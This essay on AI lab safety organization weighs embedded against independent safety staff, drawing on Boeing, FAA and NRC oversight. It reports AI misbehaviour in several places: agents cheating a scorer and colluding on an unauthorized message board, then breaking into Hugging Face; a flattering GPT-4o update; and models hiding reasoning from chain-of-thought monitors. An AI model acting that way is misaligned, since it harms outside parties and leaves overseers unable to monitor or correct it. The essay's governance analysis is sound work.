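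More than 80% of respondents also said they were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with excessive pressure. If everyone answered both questions, at least 9% were confident that the procedures existed but still feared the consequences of reporting. A lab that asks its embedded staff only whether they know how to raise a concern would miss those who know how but are afraid to.

The survey became important after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed on multiple occasions to alert the agency to potential safety or certification issues. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020.

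These findings show that formal responsibility to an outside body doesn't free people from pressure by their employer. They are weaker evidence of capture, because the survey counted people who noticed pressure, and a fully captured certifier might have reported none. The employees who failed to alert the FAA may have been afraid, captured, or honestly convinced that a problem was minor. There is also no matching survey of certifiers who did the same work from the FAA's own offices.

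Boeing's material on the survey mentioned another source of conflict, asking employees to approve technical proposals they had developed. Embedded specialists can face the same conflict because advocates of embedding want them to fix problems themselves. In the case of the faked tests, the researcher who helps repair the checker has a stake in the repair. She should still do the work, but someone else should decide whether it succeeded.

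### Resident inspectors and rotation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also places staff with the companies they check. Its resident inspectors work at a nuclear plant every day, but the NRC employs them, and the plant's managers don't write their performance reviews or decide their pay. The NRC still limits how long inspectors may stay at one site, which suggests that it considers daily contact alone a risk to their independence.

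In 1997, the NRC asked its staff to weigh objectivity against continuity of expertise when considering how long inspectors should stay in a post (NRC, 1997). *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) reports that the commission extended the limit from seven years to ten in September 2025 because it was having difficulty filling the posts. The commission also asked for a later assessment of how the change affected recruitment. The extension shows how a shortage of qualified people can weaken a rule meant to protect independence, but it isn't evidence that inspectors stay objective for ten years. AI labs also have few safety specialists, so they could face the same pressure.

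The NRC also uses cheaper measures. In instructions issued in June, apparently for nuclear fuel sites, the NRC (2026) tells resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". A lab could send each embedded specialist to another team for a week every few months. She would see which faults that team refuses to accept, and might notice that she has stopped objecting to the same faults in her own team.

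The instructions also allow about three months for a new inspector to work alongside the old one. This preserves knowledge but costs more when people move often. The overlap adds 2.5% to the cost of a ten-year posting and 12.5% to the cost of a two-year posting. A lab would probably still need the shorter posting, since a specialist could see dozens of releases in ten years.

A lab can also rotate the people who judge its models. In 2025 the leadership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rotated on one-year terms, which a spokesperson said would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A leader with a one-year term has little time to become too comfortable with the product teams, but also little time to win the authority needed to oppose them.

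### Accounts from AI labs

There is much less first-hand evidence from the labs themselves. The best-known accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly come from people in separate safety groups, such as Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind, or from people who left after a dispute. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 worked on safety and alignment teams, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so their accounts provide little evidence about specialists in product teams.

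Their complaints, which OpenAI disputes, also concern overt pressure. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, wrote that a lab can't build AGI safely if "the people closest to the risks are afraid to speak", as The Indian Express reported. People who are afraid to speak still have concerns, even if they don't voice them. Devin Kim, the former xAI engineer who is suing the company, likewise says he kept complaining until xAI fired him.

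This leaves outsiders with a biased sample. Specialists who resist are more likely to end up in a public dispute, while those who gradually adopt their manager's view have no reason to go public. Hearing from a few contented specialists wouldn't show whether embedded staff stay independent either, because a captured specialist and an independent one might both say the job is going well. A lab could learn more by repeating the rating exercise every year with the same faults and the same people. If specialists rate their own team's faults as milder each time but can't name a fact that changed their minds, they are probably being captured.

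### Outside review and the right to escalate

Taking the performance review away from the product manager removes one cause of capture, but the controller research suggests it may create role conflict. The lab could reduce the conflict by giving the specialist a short list of findings she must always report and showing the manager the list before she joins the team. He would then have less reason to see a report as a betrayal.

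The outside reviewer also needs to know what the specialist missed. If he reads only her reports, a captured specialist who makes few complaints may look like one whose model is good. He could instead repeat her tests on some of the models she has passed. If he picks each launch with a one-in-five chance, the probability that he checks at least one of ten launches is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The controller at Splash had little reason to fear such a check. Repeating the tests can also expose capture, because the reviewer hasn't spent two years getting used to the faults, but it takes compute and the time of people who know the system nearly as well as she does.

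A right to escalate, or take an objection to someone above the manager, helps mainly against overt pressure. Boeing's survey suggests that staff may know about such a right and still be afraid to use it. Protection from retaliation would help them, but not a captured specialist, who has adopted the team's priorities and so sees nothing to escalate.

The lab could make some escalation automatic. If a rule had been in place from the specialist's first day sending any model with more than 1% false reports to the central group, the rate could not have risen to 3% without a decision by someone outside the team. Such limits work only for faults that somebody foresaw and can measure. The team will also be tempted to redefine a false report when the rate just exceeds the limit, so the central group should control the definition.

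### When a separate group is captured

Defenders of embedding reply that executives can also compromise a standalone group's independence by controlling its budget and appointments. OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get the compute it wanted. Obsolete reported that the company also removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team in 2024 without a public announcement. A new head who has seen this may become more cautious even if no one threatens her.

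Even an outside regulator may defer to the company it oversees. The House Transportation Committee reported that FAA managers, who were neither based at Boeing nor evaluated by it, had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In a draft survey, many FAA employees said that their senior leaders cared more about helping the industry achieve its goals.

Centralizing safety work doesn't guarantee its independence, but capture does different damage in a centralized organization than in an embedded one. Suppose a lab has ten teams, each with its own safety specialist, and each specialist has a 30% chance of being captured, independently of the others. On average three teams lose their check, and the chance that all ten do is less than one in 100,000. If the lab instead relies on one head of safety with the same 30% chance, the average loss is the same, but either all ten teams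 lose their check or none does. In practice, the embedded specialists' risks may not be independent of each other, since a chief executive who is impatient with safety work can influence all ten of their managers.

Capture at the top is at least easier to see, because somebody has to cut a budget, replace a leader or overrule an expert, and staff can record it, as FAA officials did. An embedded specialist can stop worrying about a fault without any such event to record. A lab could make capture at the top harder by requiring the board's consent to replace the head of safety and by announcing any replacement. In the product teams, it would need to keep checking the specialists' judgement even when nobody has complained.

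## Safety built into training or checked before release

Where safety specialists work affects when they first see a model, so disputes about embedding are partly disputes about timing.

### What training and launch review can change

During training, a lab can change what a model knows and what it tends to do. How hard these choices are to undo depends on the stage of training. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company could therefore keep its pre-training, but it might have had to start again if the fault had come from the pre-training data.

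A launch reviewer has to work with the model as it is. If the model fails, she can ask the company to put a filter around it, write a new system prompt, delay the release or cancel it. Filters and prompts don't remove what the model has learned, but they may be enough if the company keeps the model on its own servers, where every request has to pass through them. They offer little protection once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters and retrain it.

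### A test of data filtering

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of biology useful for making weapons if its pre-training data left that biology out. A developer has to make this change before pre-training, so they trained their own models from scratch.

Their full filter had two steps. A program searched each document for terms on a list and passed any document with fewer than two, more than 90% of the total. A small language model then separated dangerous biology from ordinary science in the rest. This took less than 1% as much compute as the training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a smaller, final batch.

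Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

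The filter's main advantage was that it was hard to undo. The filtered models still learned little of the missing biology when the researchers retrained them on about 300 million tokens of it, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

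However, the filtered models answered questions about dangerous subjects well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool might find and use what its training had left out. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. The models were also small by current standards, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

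For a lab deciding where to put its specialists, the most important result is how much compute the filter required. It added less than 1% to the total because the researchers applied it before training. A lab that chose the same filter afterwards would have to repeat the training, which would take more than a hundred times as much compute as the filter itself. No launch reviewer could expect that two weeks before a release, so somebody has to raise filtering months earlier with the people who assemble the data.

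That person also needs to know some biology. In the final batch of data, the small language model cleared nearly half the documents the word list had caught, so a team that relied on the list alone could throw away a lot of useful science. An engineer would reasonably object to that loss, and a specialist working with her could help set a better threshold.

Filtering training data works best against dangers that come from specialized knowledge. It couldn't prevent a model from flattering users, because flattery isn't confined to a few documents and the model can also learn it from the lab's own rewards.

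### How GPT-4o's flattery got through

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was one of about five major updates in a year. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the result. According to OpenAI, the changes this time concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The reward had seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

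The combined model generally did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in such a trial, so even a completely independent reviewer who relied on it could have missed the fault.

Some expert testers had doubts, mostly about the model's tone and style, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. But no launch test measured it, and OpenAI put users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts.

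OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and restoring the old version took about 24 hours. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Besides making bad behaviour grounds for blocking a launch, OpenAI promised to test for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected subtle effects. Most of these changes concerned review, although OpenAI also promised in its first statement to refine the training.

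An embedded specialist would have had the earliest chance to catch the fault. When the team proposed the thumbs-up reward, she could have asked what kinds of answers get a thumbs-up and compared small training runs with and without the reward. She might still have missed the problem, because each change looked good on its own. A standalone research group might have understood the danger better, but OpenAI already had research on emotional reliance and did not use it in its launch process.

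A hub would probably have had the best chance of preventing the problem if it had turned the Model Spec's rule against flattery into a required test. The team would have run the test on the combined model before release, while it could still reduce the weight of the new reward. A reviewer with the power to block a launch based on the testers' judgment could also have stopped it at the last moment. But without a test result as evidence, she would have needed unusual authority to hold back a model that users liked.

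### Faster releases

Testers need time to find faults like GPT-4o's flattery, but labs have been releasing models faster. OpenAI's five updates in the year to May 2025 came about ten weeks apart on average. By July 2026, Mark Chen was telling staff that release cycles had become much shorter. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. After resigning, he said the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety practices.

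Release dates are only indirect evidence about testing time. A lab can test one model while it trains the next, and it can automate many of the tests. Hands-on testing is harder to speed up, because people have to use a model for a while before they notice anything odd about it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that the company's new safety requirements were slowing its releases, so the trend may have reversed in at least one lab.

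### Harm before any launch

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability without all the safeguards it applies to released models. Most of the attack came from agents running on a research model the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

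OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, relays these figures from METR.

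The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI later found that its scorer was less strict than the agents had assumed, so the cheating did not improve their scores.

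Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the system, but those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed, the agents rebuilt the message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

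A launch review could not have prevented the attack, because there was no launch. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework applied its formal risk assessment to models released outside the company, and only in some cases to models used internally.

Better training might have helped. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training had reinforced it. A specialist watching that run closely might have corrected the rewards. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models for recognizing an impossible task and stopping safely.

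Safeguards outside the model might have helped as much. In tests after the incident, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the system prompt and software that ChatGPT customers use. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they were not running on the tests that led to the breach. The company estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors after learning what to look for, so the early July versions might have done worse.

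The incident also shows that being close to the work isn't enough. Someone at OpenAI saw the strange behaviour in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

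### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power use them. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea earlier, by requiring labs to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

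The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Someone writing a case would have to support several claims about the run, and the table pairs four of them with measures from the guidelines and with what happened at OpenAI before the attack.

| Claim | What the guidelines suggest | What happened at OpenAI |
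|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | People and AI agents review the training data, and scoring penalizes attempts to exploit the task | Complicated cheating increased during a training run |
| The model cannot escape its test environment | The lab repeatedly attacks the environment with versions of the model | OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents found unknown flaws |
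| Staff would notice dangerous behaviour | Monitors watch the run live, and nobody can alter the records | The monitors were not running on these tests |
| Somebody would stop the run in time | The run pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert | A team saw warning signs in May, but the tests resumed in July |

A safety case would probably have exposed the missing monitors, because its author would have had to ask whether they were running. The test environment is a more worrying example, because OpenAI had evidence that it was secure, but that evidence was misleading. A judge who only checked that each claim had evidence would have approved the tests.

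Other guidelines protect the evidence. Automated graders should not have access to a model's chain of thought, since the model could learn to write reasoning that earns a high score and hides its intentions. Labs should also track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and keep records of its actions in storage that no one can edit. The August investigation gave OpenAI a good reason to protect those records, because 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, noze reported.

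Mowshowitz thought that fully adopting the guidelines would be a large improvement but would not be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on lists of known risks. He also wanted labs to count an attempt at dangerous behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

### Who writes the case and who judges it

Under OpenAI's proposed training safety principles, the senior research managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and incident response, and their performance reviews would consider both, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Their teams would presumably write most of the case, because they know which data, rewards and environments they used. OpenAI hopes this will encourage training teams to take up safety work, as supporters of the shared-responsibility model want. But these teams would also have a reason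 to make the run look safe, since they want it to go ahead.

Several senior managers would judge the case, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why.

Giving a research lead a veto over her own project does little harm, because she can't approve the project alone. The strength of the check depends on how independently the others decide. Suppose each of three judges has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance falls to 75% if one judge always follows another, and to 50% if all three always agree.

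OpenAI's judges may not be very independent of each other. Since the July merger the head of safety has reported to Mia Glaese, so two of the vetoes could belong to a manager and her subordinate. The chief scientist is also a research leader. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that a single level of management doesn't hold them all. However, adding vetoes also stops more harmless runs. If three independent judges each wrongly object to one harmless run in ten, together they will stop 27% of harmless runs.

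For Astra, OpenAI later introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. By November 2026, it required a safety review before any frontier model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them.

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, plans to have six people work within the company for four months to check its claims, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, whether models try to do so in demanding tests, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case would have to answer much the same questions.

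Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Its role is to assess and report, so its influence on a training run will depend on whether the people with vetoes act on its findings.

### Dividing the work

A lab can have both early safety involvement and an independent counterweight if it stops leaving independent review until the end. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* presented the two as competing aims.

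Embedded staff are better placed to build safety into a model, but people who did not build the model are better placed to judge the result, because they have no earlier decision to defend. These evaluators also need their own measures, since thumbs-up ratings would have misled them about GPT-4o too.

The judges should see the training plan before the run begins, when it is still easy to change. But a judge who suggests a different reward at that stage will later be judging a model trained on her own suggestion. A lab could avoid this conflict by having one person review the plan and another review the finished model.

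A small lab may not have enough specialists to separate those who build models from those who judge them. If it has two model teams with a specialist in each, it could ask each specialist to judge the other team's model. Both would know enough about training to find the weak points in a safety case without having to judge their own managers' launches. They might be lenient with each other, so someone outside both teams should occasionally repeat their tests.

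## Access to models, computing power and training decisions

A specialist who judges another team's model needs to run it, read its training records and get computing power for her own tests. Without this access, it matters little whether she reports to a product manager or to a head of safety. A lab's organization chart may therefore matter less than what its safety staff can see, use and change. OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 partly supports this view, though it also shows how quickly a lab can take access away.

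### What safety staff need access to

A researcher who can only send questions to an unreleased model sees just its answers. If she also has its weights, she can examine its internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some tests as tests. With checkpoints saved during training, she can find out when a fault appeared.

She can use the training logs to find out why the fault appeared, because they record what the model tried and which attempts earned a reward. In the invented case of the faked tests, the logs would contain thousands of rewarded attempts in which the model never ran a test. To confirm the cause, she needs enough compute to repeat a small part of the training without the suspect reward and see whether the fault goes away. If she can't do this, a busy manager can easily dismiss her suspicion.

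Advocates of embedding point out that a safety researcher also needs a place in the meetings where engineers plan a training run. The most powerful kind of access is the right to add or remove a training objective, meaning something that earns the model a reward, because it lets her change the model herself instead of persuading others to do so. For example, she could reward the model for admitting that it hasn't run a test. Labs have reason to be careful with this right, given the side effects that Rohin Shah described at Google DeepMind.

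A safety researcher's position in the lab affects how much access to models, computing power and training decisions she gets without asking. An embedded specialist will usually hear about her team's meetings and be able to read its logs, but her manager decides whether she gets chips. The head of a standalone group may have her own chips but still wait two weeks for the training team to send her a checkpoint.

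### What a share of compute buys

The terms on which a safety group gets compute can matter as much as the amount. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab with 10,000 chips is choosing between two arrangements for its safety group. Under the first, the group always has 200 chips (2%) reserved. Under the second, it joins a priority queue and can use up to 600 chips, but it can lose all of them to a large training run, which lasts for eight weeks of a 13-week quarter.

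| | Reserved share | Priority queue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200 | 600 when the large run doesn't need them |
| Weeks available | 13 | 5 |
| Total for the quarter | 2,600 chip-weeks | 3,000 chip-weeks |
| Total during the large run | 1,600 chip-weeks | 0 |

The queue supplies about 15% more compute than the reserved share over the quarter. But if the large run takes one week longer than planned, the queue supplies only 2,400 chip-weeks, less than the reserved share.

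The queue also suits some experiments better than others. If a study needs 200 chips for six weeks, the group can use the reserved share to finish two such studies in the quarter, one after the other. With the queue it can start three at once, but the large run interrupts them all after five weeks. The group could save its work and resume later, or spread each study over all 600 chips. If the work divides perfectly, each study then takes two weeks and the group finishes two, as many as with the reserved share.

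The biggest difference is during the eight weeks of the large run. The queue gives the group no chips for testing the new model's checkpoints while the training team can still change the rewards. A group that studies older models might still reasonably prefer the queue. A lab could also reserve a small block of chips for testing models in training and let the group queue for everything else.

Despite the company's 20% compute pledge, OpenAI's Superalignment team had to request chips through a budget that executives reviewed every quarter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. He also thought that advances in alignment and monitoring had usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. If he is right, a safety group without chips will be slow to test the ideas it has and will miss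 others altogether.

Safety staff may find it easier to get compute for work that a launch depends on. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all outside use of the model that involved tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A research group can rarely tie its request for compute to a launch.

### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

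Astra is a good case for studying access because its design affected the AI monitors that safety staff rely on to read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that this monitoring could work far better than watching only what a model does. In a later study, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

A conventional language model passes information once through a stack of layers, from first to last, and then produces a token. With recurrent depth, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once before producing the next token. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. It would also do more of its reasoning between tokens, where there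 is no text for a monitor to read.

The Information revealed OpenAI's use of the technique just before Astra's release. Fortune (2026) reported that it could reduce the computing power needed for each request, which gives other labs a commercial reason to copy it. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, was alarmed because that investigation had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. He accepted that the amount of hidden reasoning in Astra seemed limited. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that collected the reactions, reports that he mainly feared labs would keep increasing it until almost all of their models' reasoning was hidden.

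Pachocki replied within hours. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means roughly how many steps in a row a model can take before it has to write something:

depth per token ≈ number of layers × number of passes through them

A hypothetical model with 100 layers would have a depth of 100 with one pass, 200 with two and 10,000 with a hundred. Pachocki's reply rules out anything like a hundred passes. It reassured several critics, but outsiders can't check it without knowing more about the design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to measure hidden steps, and Redwood wants labs to share information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

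Depth is also an incomplete guide to how much a model can think without writing, because a better-trained model may do more with each step. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve with no written reasoning. It measured difficulty by a time horizon, which was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, a more than eightfold increase. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its result too high.

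### How far monitorability fell, and why

OpenAI disclosed that Astra's chains of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, mostly because they were shorter. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. The kind of monitor OpenAI uses in practice, which sees both actions and reasoning, generally did worse with Astra.

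Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote while reasoning. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models problems with instructions on how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The skill is harmless in itself, but a model that can control its reasoning on request may also be able to leave information out of it.

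On the other hand, OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objected that some of OpenAI's evidence for good behaviour came from reading the chain of thought, which had just become less reliable. Astra may have been flagged less often because its misbehaviour was harder to detect, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

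People also disagree about the cause. OpenAI was "quite confident" that design changes did not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. Pachocki said the wider decline occurred because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything. The essay's author thought the decline was too large for greater ability alone to explain and suspected that recurrent depth and other changes in training had contributed.

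A lab could test whether recurrent depth affects how easily monitors detect a model's misbehavior by training two smaller models on the same data, one with recurrent depth and one without, and comparing them. The result might not hold for a model as large as Astra. The experiment requires the code, the data and a lot of compute. An outside critic has none of these, and a safety researcher inside the lab may have to request them from the people whose design she is testing.

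### The safety staff's part in the design

OpenAI knew about the danger well before it released Astra. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several labs and institutes, argued that labs should protect their ability to read models' reasoning. Jasmine Wang and Pachocki co-wrote it. According to The Information, the paper cited research on a technique similar to the one OpenAI later used in Astra. Korbak was working at OpenAI by November 2025, when his *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* listed a move towards hidden reasoning among the threats to monitoring and urged labs to measure monitorability when making decisions about training.

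No public account establishes whether OpenAI consulted its safety staff before choosing recurrent depth, or whether anyone could have blocked that choice. OpenAI may have limited the technique partly to protect monitoring, as *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests. If so, the limit could be a large success for the safety staff that outsiders cannot see. But Pachocki had signed the 2025 paper, and he might have set the same limit even if the company had employed no safety researchers.

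OpenAI has tried not to train its models on what their reasoning looks like, so that they don't learn to hide their intentions. Pachocki wrote that when the company released its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from customers mainly to protect it from such training over the long term. In effect, OpenAI kept an objective out of training for a safety reason. It did so because the people who developed the models understood that reason, and how the company organized its safety work may have had little to do with it.

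The safety staff's work after the design was chosen is better documented. Korbak spent weeks looking for the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. He found that this control had increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and that it was associated with the ability to solve problems without writing. He needed results from different points in training to learn this. OpenAI announced that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model was aligned, but gave no figure for the limit.

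In November OpenAI added that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. If the results can change a training run, safety staff can influence development earlier than they are known to have done with Astra. To judge how much earlier, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI requires an estimate of the effect on monitoring before it settles on a new design.

### The October dismissals

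About a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on monitorability, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. According to Balesni, all three were also pressing for an industry-wide commitment to preserve monitoring.

OpenAI denied punishing them for raising concerns and said it encouraged employees to discuss such concerns internally. It told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust their work required. According to Understanding AI, the company has also said that this was a special case and that it is very forgiving of honest mistakes.

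The three researchers each reported a different conversation. Korbak's was about his communication with METR. He had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and said he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. Balesni said the company had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Korbak and colleagues added in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and coordinated his work with board members and senior executives.

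Wang said the only reason she had heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of The Information's article about Astra. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to agree on limits with other labs.

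The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says it had established procedures, while the researchers say the investigation was unprecedented and that they followed the norms of the time. Both could be partly right if the company had general rules on confidential information but none written for this kind of work. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, including its former employees' privacy. Both sides would also have a motive to deny or play down any wrongdoing, whether that was OpenAI punishing people for raising concerns or the researchers mishandling information.

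Balesni could reach board members, and Korbak was studying one of the company's most important technical problems, so the dismissals don't show that the three lacked influence. They also don't show that OpenAI disliked Korbak's findings. In September he had publicly agreed with the company that neither Astra's architecture nor direct pressure on its reasoning explained the fall in monitorability. He and Balesni believe they were dismissed for their wider warnings or their work with outsiders, but people outside OpenAI can't confirm the motive.

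The case does show that all of this access depended on the company's continued trust. The researchers lost their models, data and colleagues at once, and had no public right of appeal to get them back. The same would have been true in a standalone group or a product team. The view that access matters more than position therefore needs qualifying, because somebody in the organization decides who keeps that access.

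Employees who remain may also use their access less. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Their evidence comes from people they know, so it may not represent the whole staff. But written rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because a researcher who doesn't know whether she may send METR a log file will probably not send it.

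### Assessors with a seat inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some of these assessors will work on OpenAI's premises, but they don't depend on its managers for promotion, so they have a better claim to independence than most employees. However, their access is narrower than an employee's.

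Apollo's team can read relevant code and data, query checkpoints, and study the reasoning and rewards from training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. METR may set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the company's tests of alignment after training, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as Mowshowitz noted.

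| Kind of access | What OpenAI offers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Selected models and checkpoints | Each assessor has an agreed scope |
| Compute | Tools and compute for Apollo's and Transluce's tests | OpenAI supplies them |
| Training records | Data, rewards and monitoring records for agreed work | OpenAI can withhold some material |
| Conversations about training | Discussions with approved staff | Assessors can't read the internal chat |
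| Training objectives | A chance to report faults to researchers | OpenAI decides what to change |

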